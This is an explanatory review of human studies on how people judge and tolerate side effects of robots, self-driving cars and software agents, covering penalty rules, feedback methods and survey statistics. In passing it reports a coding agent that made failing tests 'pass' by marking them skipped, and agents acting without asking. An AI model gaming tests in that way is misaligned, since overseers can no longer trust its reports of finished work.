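# How people judge and tolerate the side effects of autonomous agents: the human studies

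## What counts as a side effect and how judgments of it are measured

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that works out for itself which actions to take towards a goal, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a self-driving car or a software agent that handles files and email. An agent can finish its job and still leave behind something its user did not want, such as water on a wall or a file nobody asked for. Researchers call this a side effect. Much of the technical research is on algorithms that avoid side effects, and these algorithms need information about which effects people mind and how much. Other studies gather that information from people through surveys, experiments with robots and software, and reports from daily use.

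### The box and the rug

A side effect is an unintended, undesirable result of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended result. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot plans with a model, an internal description of the room that covers what the job requires: where the box is, where it must go and how long each push takes. The designers overlooked the effect of pushing a box over a rug, so the model leaves it out. The shortest route crosses the rug, so the robot pushes the box over it, finishing as quickly as possible but dirtying the rug.

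Saisubramanian and colleagues write N(ζ, E) for the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows path ζ in environment E. If a robot's path across a rug might dirty it, the same path across a bare floor gives a probability of zero. A second function gives the penalty for the effect and includes a term for the particular user's tolerance, so the same dirty rug can carry different penalties for different owners. Better sensors would not measure that tolerance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that a robot may detect the scratch it made on a wall and still have no information that the scratch is undesirable.

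Some authors use the term more broadly. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* defines a side effect by the change in the real world, whether or not the change is negative. The narrower sense suits studies of human judgment, but researchers who use it to present an effect as a side effect have already decided that the effect is unwelcome, so their participants can mostly say only how unwelcome it is.

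### Task errors and wrong goals

An error is a failure in the task itself, such as a robot abandoning the box halfway across the room, even if it damages nothing. Some events are both errors and side effects. A robot that drops the box on a vase has failed to deliver the box and has also broken the vase. Research on side effects usually tries to exclude plain failure. The 2020 overview sets system failure aside, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which collected users' complaints about software agents, excluded pure limits of capability, such as an agent failing to solve a coding problem.

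Many experiments with robots measure reactions to errors, so they provide only partial evidence about side effects. A participant who watches a robot drop a plate reacts to both the failed delivery and the broken pieces, and a single rating cannot separate the two. When a robot delivers a box but leaves dirt on a rug, the rug's owner can weigh the dirt against the completed delivery in deciding whether to tolerate it. Errors also tend to appear in the result of the task, where the user is already looking, while a side effect such as dirt on a rug in another room can go unnoticed for days.

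A wrongly specified goal rewards the agent for something other than what the user wants. Mittal and colleagues reproduce a complaint about a coding agent that was told to make failing tests pass and marked them to be skipped. This met the letter of the instruction, but the user presumably wanted working code. The box-pushing robot, by contrast, has the right goal, because its owner wants the box moved quickly and would still want that after seeing the rug.

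The boundary is not sharp, because the missing rug can also be described as an omission from the goal. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) traces side effects to an incomplete reward function, the numerical score that an agent tries to maximise. The 2020 overview gives a practical reason to keep the two problems apart. If every route crosses a rug, the owner may learn of the dirt, see that the robot cannot avoid it, and accept the robot as it is, in which case her goal needs no change even though the side effect remains.

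### How a penalty changes the choice of route

A learned penalty is a cost for side effects that an agent estimates from human judgments and weighs against its task. Two rules bring it into the choice. Write V for a route's value to the task and P for its total side-effect penalty. The weighted rule picks the route that maximises

V − λP

where the weight λ fixes how much task value one unit of penalty is worth. Anand and Saisubramanian use a version with a separate weight on each term. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses a relative of the rule in which P measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline state. That variant needs no human judgments, at the price that it may penalise changes nobody minds.

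The slack rule picks the route with the smallest P among all routes that satisfy

V* − V ≤ δ

where V* is the value of the best route for the task alone. The number δ is the slack, the largest loss in task performance that the user allows in order to reduce side effects.

To illustrate the difference, suppose three routes lead to the goal. Each move takes one unit of time, and each rug square the box crosses adds a penalty of 5, the value Saisubramanian and colleagues assign to a mild side effect in their simulations.

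| Route | Moves | Rug squares crossed | Penalty | Weighted rule picks it when | Slack rule picks it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 12 | 4 | 20 | λ is below 0.2 | δ is below 3 |
| Short detour | 15 | 1 | 5 | λ is between 0.2 and 1 | δ is at least 3 and below 8 |
| Full detour | 20 | 0 | 0 | λ is above 1 | δ is 8 or more |

The two rules require different information from people. For the weighted rule, someone has to supply an exchange rate between time and dirt, and the scale of the penalties matters. If people's severity figures all double, the switching points in the table halve, and a robot with λ at 0.6 moves from the short detour to the full one. The slack rule still gives the same route, because doubling every penalty leaves their order unchanged. The owner only has to say how many extra moves she will put up with. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer slack partly for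 this reason: the task may be measured in minutes and the side effect in cleaning bills, and a weight that combines them has to be tuned. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the weighted method they used as a comparison, and reported the results at 0.8.

Slack has its own weakness, which is that the agent will use it to avoid side effects however poor the trade looks to the owner. In the example, raising slack from 3 to 8 moves makes the agent take five extra moves to save one square of rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and show how to compute the least slack that avoids side effects altogether, by removing every action that causes one, solving the task again and taking the difference in value. In the example, that is 8 moves. If rugs cover the whole floor, no finite slack is enough. Because the rule always puts the task first, its designers do not recommend it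 where a side effect could endanger someone.

Both rules depend on the relative size of penalties. The simulations set the penalty for a mild effect at 5 and for a severe one at 10, so two mild effects count as much as one severe effect. The designers chose that ratio, and studies of severity can test whether people would choose it too.

A penalty on side effects can also suppress behaviour that people want. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on language models did one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising this harm cut it from 43.9% to 24.1% of what the paper calls trap favours. But the agents also granted favours less often, with the rate falling from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same margin. Automatic feedback that traced broken code to its cause led to less harm (20.7%)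 and more favours (87%) than the penalty did. A study that reports only a fall in side effects therefore doesn't show whether useful behaviour fell too.

### Three ways to collect judgments

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) studied how an agent could learn the penalty after deployment, either from several kinds of human feedback or from its own exploration. Three kinds of feedback matter most for the human studies.

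Approval feedback is a person's yes-or-no judgment of an action the agent took or proposes to take. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' version, the robot picks situations and actions at random ("push the box forward, here, on the rug") and the person approves or disapproves. An approved action gets a penalty of zero and a disapproved one gets a fixed penalty. A strict judge rejects every action with a side effect, so a smudge gets the same penalty as a ruined carpet. If a lenient judge rejects only actions with severe side effects, the data don't show the mild ones. Anand and Saisubramanian add a richer form in which the person also states how severe each rejected action is. All these forms require people to judge single actions without seeing the whole route, which they may find hard.

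With corrections, a person has to watch the robot throughout its usual route, stop it at an unacceptable action and name a better one. The learning procedure then marks every action except the better one as unacceptable in that position, although the person has rejected only one. It marks everything the person let pass as acceptable, including any side effects they overlooked.

In a demonstration, the person performs the task from start to finish, and the robot compares that route with its own. Wherever the two differ, the procedure counts the robot's action as having a side effect. This inference is unreliable, since the owner may have walked round the rug to avoid the dirt or because she always goes by the window. Demonstrations also give no information about parts of the room the person never entered.

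Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback, when given, is immediate and accurate, and they simulate it in most of their tests. Real people miss some effects and disagree with one another, so how far their feedback departs from this assumption has to be measured.

### Noticing, severity, tolerance and consistency

A study can measure four things about the owner of the rug: whether she notices the dirt, how serious she says it is (severity), whether she would keep using the robot or let it finish despite the dirt (tolerance), and whether she would give the same answer next week or her neighbour would agree with it.

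Noticeability is easy to confuse with the detection rate. Noticeability is how easily people expect to notice an effect, which a questionnaire can measure. The detection rate is the share of people who do notice it, which an experimenter can measure only by producing a real effect and counting who notices. The two can differ. For example, the owner may feel sure that she would spot a dirty rug and then walk past it without noticing.

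How serious people think a side effect is also doesn't always determine whether they tolerate it. The owner may call a stain serious but put up with it because no other route exists, or call it trivial but refuse to put up with it because the detour would take only two seconds. Formal work sets two limits on tolerance. Slack limits how much task performance the user gives up. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) adds a threshold for the side effect itself. The person leaves the room alone if the side effect is below that threshold, and otherwise looks for a worthwhile change, such as moving the rug. Respondents to a survey question such as "would you tolerate this?", which the same paper put to members of the public, have to guess how much delay the alternative would cause.

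### Five-point scales

Studies often record such judgments on a scale from 1 to 5 with labelled ends. Mittal and colleagues used three. Severity ran from "not at all serious" to "extremely serious", noticeability from "not at all easy" to "extremely easy" to notice, and willingness to delegate in future from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". A high score is therefore unfavourable on the first scale and favourable on the other two. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had students rate a software agent after each task on seven such scales, including trust, success and the wish that the agent would ask before acting. They wrote the items themselves because they found no existing instrument that worked at the level of a single action. Each scale had only one question, so no other answers could offset a misreading of it.

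The numbers on a rating scale are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal. The difference between 1 and 2 may be trivial while the difference between 4 and 5 is serious. Averaging treats the steps as equal, and it can also hide disagreement. If five people answer 1 and five answer 5, the mean is 3, the same as if all ten had answered 3, but an agent designed for the average answer would suit nobody in the first group. People also use scales differently, some keeping to the middle and others to the ends. Mittal and colleagues partly accounted for this by giving each participant a separate baseline in their statistical model. A designer who puts raw ratings into the weighted rule makes the even stronger assumption that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2 and that both convert into minutes at a known rate.

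### What people say and what they do

Saying that one tolerates a dirty rug has no consequences for a survey respondent. Actions do have consequences, and they may contradict what people say. In the experiment by Pochampally and colleagues, one student told the agent to write and send an email, and it did. The student later wrote that a guardrail should have held the message until a person had reviewed it. An agent that learned only from the command would infer approval and miss the objection in the questionnaire. The paper calls such discomfort delegation regret: unease that an agent acted without authorization, even though its output was good. The email is a doubtful example of a side effect because the student had asked for it. In another task of the same experiment, the agent wrote a schedule file to the students' folders without mentioning it, which fits the definition much better.

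Open questions also undercount failures because people don't recall all the ones they have experienced. Mittal and colleagues first asked 73 experienced users of software agents to recall an occasion when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific incident of the relevant kind, and their answers covered 14 of the study's 23 categories of failure. The researchers then showed each person written scenarios for five categories, and this time at least some participants said they had experienced each category. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who judged scenarios of it said they had experienced it. However, a vivid scenario could also lead people to recognise something that never quite happened to them.

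### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people judge the same 100 robot actions as acceptable or unacceptable, with this result:

| | Second rater: acceptable | Second rater: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: acceptable | 60 | 10 |
| First rater: unacceptable | 10 | 20 |

They agree in 80 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. Part of that would arise even if they paid no attention to the actions. Each rater says "acceptable" 70% of the time, so two people answering at random at those rates would both say it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and would both say "unacceptable" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

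κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Correcting for chance matters a good deal for side effects, because most of what an agent does is harmless. If two raters disagree on 20 of 100 cases, their observed agreement is 0.80. Kappa is 0.60 if they agree on "acceptable" 40 times and on "unacceptable" 40 times, but only about 0.05 if they agree on "acceptable" 78 times and on "unacceptable" twice. A bare percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how common the unacceptable cases were. On a five-point scale, unweighted kappa also counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5; weighted versions correct for this. Kappa can also be used to measure how consistently one person judges the same cases twice.

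Pochampally and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.84, and Mittal and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.71. These figures measure agreement among researchers who sorted written comments into categories. They don't measure how far users agree that an effect is acceptable.

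## Surveys of tolerance for side effects of a cleaning robot and a self-driving car

Researchers who work on avoiding side effects usually assume that people mind even mild ones. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein checked this in 2021 with two online surveys, one about a household robot that cleans floors and pushes boxes and one about a self-driving car. They also checked whether people are willing to change their surroundings to prevent side effects, because their technique, environment shaping, depends on that willingness.

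### Who answered, and about what

The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and first asked about their familiarity with AI systems and fluency in English. They then invited 300 people, all over 30, to the main survey, citing earlier research on which workers are less likely to game a questionnaire. After discarding incomplete answers and questionnaires finished in under a minute, they had 180 valid responses for each survey.

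This procedure limits what the results can show. Nobody aged 30 or younger took part. Only 60% of the invitations led to a valid response, and the paper doesn't separate people who never replied from people whose answers the researchers rejected. The one-minute minimum was also short for a questionnaire about tolerance, trust, changes to the home and payment, so some careless answers probably remain.

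The same team reported the surveys in a second 2021 paper, *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems*, with 183 valid responses per survey. Oregon State University's *Refereed Conferences/ Journals/ Workshop/ Technical Magazine Articles* lists that paper as late-breaking work at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Saisubramanian's slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, also give 183, after the same 500 recruits and 300 invitations. Neither the slides nor the paper that gives 180 explains the three extra responses. The difference hardly matters, because three more answers would move any of the percentages that follow by less than two points. Those percentages fit a total of 180. For example, 76.66% is 138 people out of 180, and no whole number out of 183 matches it.

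Respondents considered three side effects. The robot sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. The car gives its passengers a bumpy ride by driving fast through potholes, and it jerks them by slamming on the brakes at stop signs. In each case the agent still does its job. The braking comes closest to an error in the task, because many passengers would count a smooth stop as part of driving.

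### How many people would tolerate each effect

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% (water on the wall) | 87.77% (bumps), 57.22% (hard braking) |
| Mean tolerance score from 1 to 5, with 95% confidence interval | 3.06 ± 0.197 | 3.17 ± 0.166 |
| Gave a score of 3 or more | 66.11% | 75% |
| Side effect does not change their trust | 52.22% | 50.55% |
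| Trust may suffer if the effect continues over time | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would change the surroundings or the car | 74.45% (protective sheet) | 92.5% (pothole sensor) |
| Of those, would pay for the change | 64.39% ($10) | 62.04% ($50) |

A clear majority would tolerate the wet wall and the bumps. Tolerance for hard braking is less certain, because with 180 respondents the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and the share in the wider population could be as low as half.

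The gap in acceptance between bumps and braking is 55 people, much larger than that margin. So at least 55 of the 180 respondents, or about three in ten, accepted the bumps and refused the braking. Because the same people judged both effects, the gap can't come from one group of respondents being more easygoing than another.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein interpret the gap as evidence that tolerance depends on severity. That is plausible, but they classified the braking as more severe themselves and report no severity ratings from respondents. The two effects also differ in other ways. Passengers feel bumps in cars with human drivers too, and the potholes are there no matter who drives. The car itself causes the hard braking, which may suggest that it detected the sign late. Some respondents may have rejected the braking because they saw it as a sign of bad driving, not because the jerk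 bothered them. A survey with one example of each kind can't separate these explanations.

The yes-or-no answers also fit poorly with the scores. For the robot, 138 people said they would tolerate the effect, but only 119 gave a tolerance score of 3 or more. So at least 19 people said they would tolerate the wet wall but scored their tolerance at 1 or 2. By the same subtraction, at least 23 people said they would tolerate the car's bumps but gave a low score, although some of them may have been thinking of the braking when they chose it. A designer who treated 3 as the lowest score that shows tolerance would wrongly count all these people as unwilling to tolerate the effects.

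The wording of the answer options may explain part of this. According to Saisubramanian, respondents chose between low, medium and high tolerance, but the paper doesn't report which levels counted as "willing to tolerate". If medium counted, some of the 76.66% expressed only moderate tolerance.

### How far people differ

The average scores, 3.06 and 3.17, are close to the middle of the scale. Their confidence intervals are narrow, which means the surveys measured the averages precisely. But a confidence interval narrows as more people answer, however much they disagree, so we can't conclude from these results that the typical person is moderately tolerant.

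The spread of the answers can be worked out from the interval. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the mean, and a standard error is the standard deviation s divided by the square root of the number of respondents n. So

s = margin × √n / 1.96

The standard deviation is about 1.35 for the robot (0.197 × 13.42 / 1.96) and 1.14 for the car (0.166 × 13.42 / 1.96). It would be 1.41 if respondents had divided evenly among the five scores, and 2 if half had answered 1 and half 5. The answers about the robot are therefore almost as spread out as an even split across the scale.

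The published figures also limit how many people can have given each score. The shares for the five scores must add up to 100% and match the mean, the standard deviation and the share of scores at 3 or above. These four conditions leave one share free, which can vary only within a limited range because no share can be negative. For the robot, between about 13% and 27% of respondents must have chosen 1, the lowest tolerance. If 20% chose 1, then about 14% chose 2, 20% chose 3, 32% chose 4 and 14% chose 5. For the car, between about 4% and 16% chose 1.

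At least one in eight respondents reported the lowest tolerance the scale allowed for a household robot's side effect, although the effect seemed acceptable enough on average. A single penalty fitted to the average would be too weak for those respondents.

Some of the spread may be noise. Picking scores at random would produce a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1.41 and 60% of scores at 3 or above. The robot survey's figures were fairly close, at 3.06, 1.35 and 66%. Random answering can't explain the rest of the answers, because it would not lead 88% of people to accept one effect and 57% the other. But the researchers don't report repeating any question to check whether people would give the same score again, so the survey can't separate real differences between people from carelessness. The standard deviations of 1.35 and 1.14 are therefore best taken as upper estimates of how much people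 differ.

The averages don't support a ranking of the two machines either, because they differ by 0.11, which is less than either margin of error. The car also has a single score for two side effects that respondents treated very differently, so its average mixes them in unknown proportions.

### Trust over time

About half of the respondents in each survey said that the side effect did not change their trust in the system's abilities. Another 34.44% for the robot and 42.78% for the car said that their trust might suffer if nobody reduced the effects over time. Judging from the slides, the remaining 13% and 7% probably chose the lowest of the three levels of trust, which was not trusting the system to be capable at all.

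The middle answer makes trust depend on what happens next, and many of the people who gave it must also have said that they would tolerate the effect. For the robot, 138 people would tolerate the wet wall but only 94 said that it left their trust unchanged, so at least 44 of the 138, about a third, tolerated the effect with reservations about trust. For the car and its bumps, the figure is at least 67 of 158, or 42%. These people may accept a wet wall in the first week and resent it in the tenth. A penalty with a fixed value per occurrence cannot represent that change, because it is the same for the tenth wet wall as for the first.

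Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that mitigating side effects is important for improving trust, but the answers show only that a large minority expect to lose trust in a system that never improves. The researchers didn't compare respondents whose robot had learned to stop spraying the wall with respondents whose robot had not. The published survey results also don't measure whether anyone would stop using the robot. The slides raise that possibility, citing 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues on people who abandon a system even though it outperforms humans.

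### Changing the surroundings, and paying for it

Of the respondents, 74.45% would lay down a protective sheet to guard the surface from the robot, and 92.5% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. Among those willing to use the sheet, 64.39% would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer didn't supply it. Among those willing to install the sensor, 62.04% would buy it for $50.

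These last two percentages sound higher than they are, because they leave out everyone who had already declined. As shares of all respondents they come to

0.7445 × 0.6439 ≈ 0.48 for the sheet

0.925 × 0.6204 ≈ 0.57 for the sensor

Just under half of the respondents would use the sheet and pay for it, and a little over half would do the same for the sensor. About 27% would use the sheet only if somebody else paid, and about 35% would use the sensor on that condition.

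One of the published figures is slightly wrong, because 92.5% of 180 is 166.5 people. If 166 people were willing, the 103 buyers would be 62.05% of them, almost exactly the published 62.04%. This suggests that the published percentage is a share of the willing respondents, which the paper only implies. The correction changes the 57% by a fraction of a percentage point.

Respondents' willingness to make changes shows that people can tolerate a side effect and still care about it. If 87.77% tolerate the bumps and about 92% would install the sensor, then at least about 80% said both. For the robot, the overlap is at least 51%. These overlaps are the surveys' best support for the claim that people put up with mild side effects but would like fewer of them. An agent therefore should not assume that side effects carry no penalty just because its owner keeps using it.

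The payment answers reveal something about the size of the penalty too. In environment shaping, the user chooses the change with the largest value of

(penalty before − penalty after) − cost of the change

with everything in the same units. A person who would pay $10 for the sheet therefore values the protection at $10 or more over the life of the sheet. If the robot cleans once a week and the sheet lasts a year, that is at least 19 cents per cleaning. The calculation gives only a lower limit, and only for the 48% who would pay. It says little about the others, who may not mind the water, may dislike the look of the sheet or may believe that the manufacturer should fix its own robot.

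The researchers infer that many users will pay for a change if it is affordable relative to the cost of the system. But they tried only one price for each item, so we can't tell from the answers how quickly demand would fall if the sheet cost $20 or the sensor $200. The simulations in the same paper don't help with this, because the researchers chose the costs and penalties themselves.

### Hypothetical answers to a few scenarios

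The 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues on the same research cites the CHI paper as evidence that users are generally willing to make minor changes to their surroundings. But the respondents only said that they would be willing. None of them had to dry a wall or pay $10, and fewer would probably buy or install anything in practice.

Surveys could, by contrast, understate people's tolerance. UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, presented at a robotics conference in 2024, describes an experiment in which people underestimated how much risk they were willing to take around robots. If the same holds for bumps and wet walls, more people would put up with them in practice than said so in 2021. The comparison is loose because the risk of getting in a robot's way differs from the risk of a stain, and the experiment took place online.

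The choice of scenarios limits the results more. Saisubramanian's slides list seven properties in which side effects differ:

- how severe they are
- whether anyone can reverse them
- whether the agent can avoid them
- how often they occur
- whether they occur every time or only with some probability
- whether the agent can observe them
- whether they prevent the task from being completed

The published comparison covers at most the first of these, through the bumps and the braking. Water on a wall usually dries and a jerk at a stop sign is over in a second, but a scratch on a table stays, so people who tolerate a wet wall may not tolerate a scratch. Answers also depend on how often the effects occur, and the published descriptions give no frequency. If some respondents pictured one splash a month and others pictured a splash at every cleaning, they were in effect answering different questions,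 which would add to the spread of the scores.

### The missing price in task performance

The most important omission for designing a penalty is how much avoiding the side effect would hinder the robot's task. Both the weighted rule and the slack rule depend on this. A person who tolerates a wet wall might stop doing so if the robot could keep the wall dry by taking two minutes longer. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that if avoiding the rug makes the robot take ten times as long to push the box, the user may prefer some dirt on the rug. They don't report how many users would agree, or how long the delay must be before most people change their minds.

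According to the slides, the researchers asked respondents whether they would accept slightly worse performance within a limit, such as a longer route, to reduce side effects. The slides report that respondents were "Generally willing!" and responded more favourably for the car, since human drivers also take detours to avoid bumpy roads. This supports the idea of allowing some slack in performance, but the slides don't say how much, so designers still don't have a value to use.

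The question about the pothole sensor also involves an implicit tradeoff, because the sensor limits the car's speed and so must add some travel time on a bad road. The 92.5% who would install it accepted this delay, but the published description of the question doesn't include its length.

### Choice experiments

A choice experiment can put a figure on such a trade. The researcher offers each respondent a series of options that differ in several features at once, such as duration, price and comfort, and records which one they pick. Nobody has to state how much a feature is worth to them, because the researcher estimates it from the pattern of choices. In the simplest case, the value of an option is

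U = −aT − bS

where T is the time in minutes and S is 1 if the side effect occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of a shows how much people dislike a minute, and b how much they dislike the effect. An option without the effect is equally attractive when it takes b/a minutes longer. If b is 0.6 and a is 0.2, people will accept up to three extra minutes to avoid the effect. That ratio is the exchange rate λ that the weighted rule requires, for a task measured in minutes and an effect with a penalty of 1. If a route has a single avoidable side effect, b/a is also the largest slack that makes sense, because beyond it the owner would rather have the effect.

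Researchers appear not to have run such an experiment on the side effects of household robots, or on bumps and hard braking in self-driving cars. Transport researchers have run many on other features of travel, and a few are similar enough to show what an experiment on side effects would involve.

*Potential of on-demand services for urban travel* (2021) measures how much people dislike sharing a vehicle with other passengers. Respondents would travel up to 20 minutes longer, or walk almost 5 minutes farther, to have a private ride. Both figures express the same dislike, because a minute of walking counts about four times as heavily in the model (a coefficient of roughly −0.044) as a minute in a motorised vehicle (−0.011).

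An effect of 0.22 is small in a model of this kind, even though it is equivalent to twenty minutes in a vehicle. In a standard logit model, the most common type, about 55% of people would choose an option that is better by 0.22, and 45% would choose the other. The equivalent in minutes is high mainly because people in the study hardly minded time in a vehicle, which the study attributes partly to the options differing little in travel time. In another of the study's models, in-vehicle time in motorised transport had no statistically significant effect, so an equivalent in minutes would mean very little.

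The same difficulty would arise with a cleaning robot. An owner who is at work while it cleans may not care whether it takes 40 minutes or 90, so even a slight dislike of wet walls would lead them to accept a very long delay. An owner who works from home and is waiting for the noise to stop might accept only a few extra minutes to keep the walls dry. An experiment on household robots would have to specify how the extra time affects the owner, or its result would apply only to people who happened to picture the same situation.

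Sharing a ride differs from a side effect because passengers choose it knowing what it involves, and usually pay less for it, whereas nobody chooses to have a cleaning robot wet a wall.

Studies of self-driving vehicles already use a method suited to measuring tolerance for side effects, but they leave out how the vehicle drives. *Semi-Parametric Hierarchical Bayes Estimates of New Yorkers' Willingness to Pay* (2019) uses data from an experiment in New York in which each respondent made seven choices among an Uber ride, an UberPool ride and their current means of transport. One example compared a ride with a driver (6 minutes of walking and waiting, 38 in the vehicle) with a driverless one (9 and 50 minutes) and the respondent's own car (12 and 48). The options varied in six features: time outside the vehicle, time inside it, fare, parking cost, type of engine and whether there was a driver.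 Adding a seventh, such as "brakes hard at two stop signs", would have been enough to estimate how much people would pay to avoid one of the side effects in the 2021 survey.

*Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) surveyed people who had taken a test ride in an autonomous shuttle. It found that the comfort of the ride had an important influence on public attitudes, which makes discomfort a reasonable candidate for a penalty. But the study modelled how positive people felt towards the shuttle, not how much slower a trip they would have accepted for a smoother one. Prior experience also mattered, although it was defined loosely enough to include people who had only used features such as automatic cruise control.

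The extra travel time people would accept to avoid hard braking would vary even if they all disliked it equally. *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019) tested whether people would mind travel time less in a self-driving car, where they could do something else on the way. On the whole, they did not mind it less, and the study cites earlier work suggesting that the ride may not be comfortable enough for much multitasking. But respondents' sensitivity to travel time in such cars, represented by *a* in the formula above, varied considerably. If one passenger minds each minute twice as much as another and both dislike hard braking equally, the first will accept a detour only half as long to avoid it.

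## Ratings of how serious a robot's errors are

The 2021 surveys asked about only three side effects, too few to show how people rank different kinds of harm. Human-robot interaction researchers have asked people to rate longer lists of incidents on a single scale. They usually call these incidents errors, so the lists mix failed tasks with damage the robot causes while doing a task.

### Twenty errors in the home

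*The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 50 people (32 men and 18 women, aged 19 to 63) each rated 20 errors that a domestic robot might make, from 1 ("small error") to 7 ("big error"). The study first appeared in *Human Perceptions of the Severity of Domestic Robot Errors* (2017). Participants imagined living with a robot companion, which the researchers did not describe because they wanted opinions about the errors rather than about a particular robot.

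The researchers sorted the scenarios by average rating into seven big, seven medium and six small errors. They didn't separate side effects from task errors, but the descriptions are usually clear enough to tell them apart. The last column labels the most and least serious errors this way.

| What the robot does | Mean | Standard deviation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Big errors** | | | |
| Puts a phone in the toaster when asked to charge it | 6.18 | 1.20 | Both |
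| Reveals the owner's private information to a visitor | 6.12 | 1.48 | Side effect (no task stated) |
| Leaves the cooker on after preparing dinner | 5.62 | 1.72 | Side effect |
| Leaves the pet hamster outside in very cold weather | 5.62 | 1.70 | Side effect (no task stated) |
| Forgets to remind the owner of a job interview | 5.60 | 1.52 | Task error |
| Puts leftover food in the washing machine, not the bin | 5.58 | 1.51 | Both |
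| Brings a dishwashing tablet instead of paracetamol | 5.28 | 1.94 | Task error |
| **Small errors** | | | |
| Bumps into a table, so that a vase falls and breaks | 3.90 | 1.69 | Side effect (no task stated) |
| Brings the trash to a dinner with friends as a reminder to take it out | 3.34 | 1.68 | Side effect |
| Changes the channel during the owner's favourite show | 2.98 | 1.69 | Side effect (no task stated) |
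| Shows the news on a screen facing away from the owner | 2.96 | 1.74 | Task error |
| Puts a drink on the far side of the table | 2.56 | 1.61 | Task error |
| Brings the wrong piece of a puzzle | 2.56 | 1.50 | Task error |

Four scenarios mention no task, so the errors in them count as side effects only if the robot was doing something else at the time. This is easy to imagine in the vase scenario and harder in the hamster scenario.

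Side effects appear at both ends of the list, so whether an incident is a side effect does little to predict how serious people find it. The kind of harm matters more. Raters placed three scenarios with property damage but no obvious danger near the middle of the scale: the broken vase (3.90), coffee spilled on the carpet (4.08) and a T-shirt burned during ironing (4.44). A robot that heats up a fruit juice its owner wanted cold scored about the same (4.40). The toaster, the cooker and the dishwashing tablet scored much higher, although nothing had burned yet and nobody had swallowed anything. A possible fire or poisoning apparently worried people more than property damage that had already happened.

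Danger can't explain the whole order, because the leaked secret and the missed reminder also scored high. The rule that some participants gave doesn't explain it either. About half of the participants answered optional questions that asked for their own examples, and 60% of those said that an error is small if someone can reverse it and the robot can take care of it. By that rule, the vase should have scored high and the washing machine low, since an owner can clean a washing machine, but the ratings were the reverse.

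The boundary between the groups deserves little weight. According to the article, errors with a mean above 4 are big and those with a mean below 4 are small, yet the medium errors have means from 4.04 to 4.70. The published groups match a rule that drops the decimals, so that any mean of at least 4 but below 5 counts as medium. This makes the vase a small error and the coffee stain a medium one, although their means differ by 0.18 and each has a margin of error of about half a point.

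The 2017 paper describes the ratings as consistent. That is more true of the average ratings than of individual ones, since for 16 of the 20 scenarios at least one person gave a rating of 1 and another gave a 7.

Neither age nor gender made a significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule one out. With a typical standard deviation of 1.7, the standard error of the difference between 32 men and 18 women is

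1.7 × √(1/32 + 1/18) ≈ 0.50

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. If women really rated a typical scenario one point higher than men, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

### Risk to people and damage to things

The scenarios in the questionnaire differ in so many ways that the effect of danger is hard to isolate. Adubor, St. John and Steinfeld (2017) studied it more directly in *Personal Safety is More Important Than Cost of Damage During Robot Failure*. Participants watched staged video clips of a robot failing and filled in questionnaires, according to the description of the method in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* by Morales, Carter and colleagues. They rated falling drinking glasses as more serious than a falling laptop, although the laptop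 would cost far more to replace and the researchers had expected severity ratings to follow the cost of the damage. The researchers attribute this to the risk that viewers saw to themselves from being close to breaking glass.

This may also help explain the low rating for the vase, which breaks in an entrance hall with nobody described as being nearby. If distance from the breakage matters this much, a fixed penalty for each type of object ("glass broken: 5") would be wrong in many situations. The penalty would need to be higher when a person is standing beside the table than when the room is empty, and raters would need to know which case they are judging.

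In interviews for the *REX* (2024) user study, which examined how a household robot should repair and explain its failures, participants also considered safety risks the most severe, followed by risks of complexity and then of privacy. One participant did not care about efficiency at all when safety was at risk and just wanted the robot to stop. In terms of the slack rule, that person would allow unlimited slack to prevent an injury, but designers should not assume the same for preventing a dirty rug.

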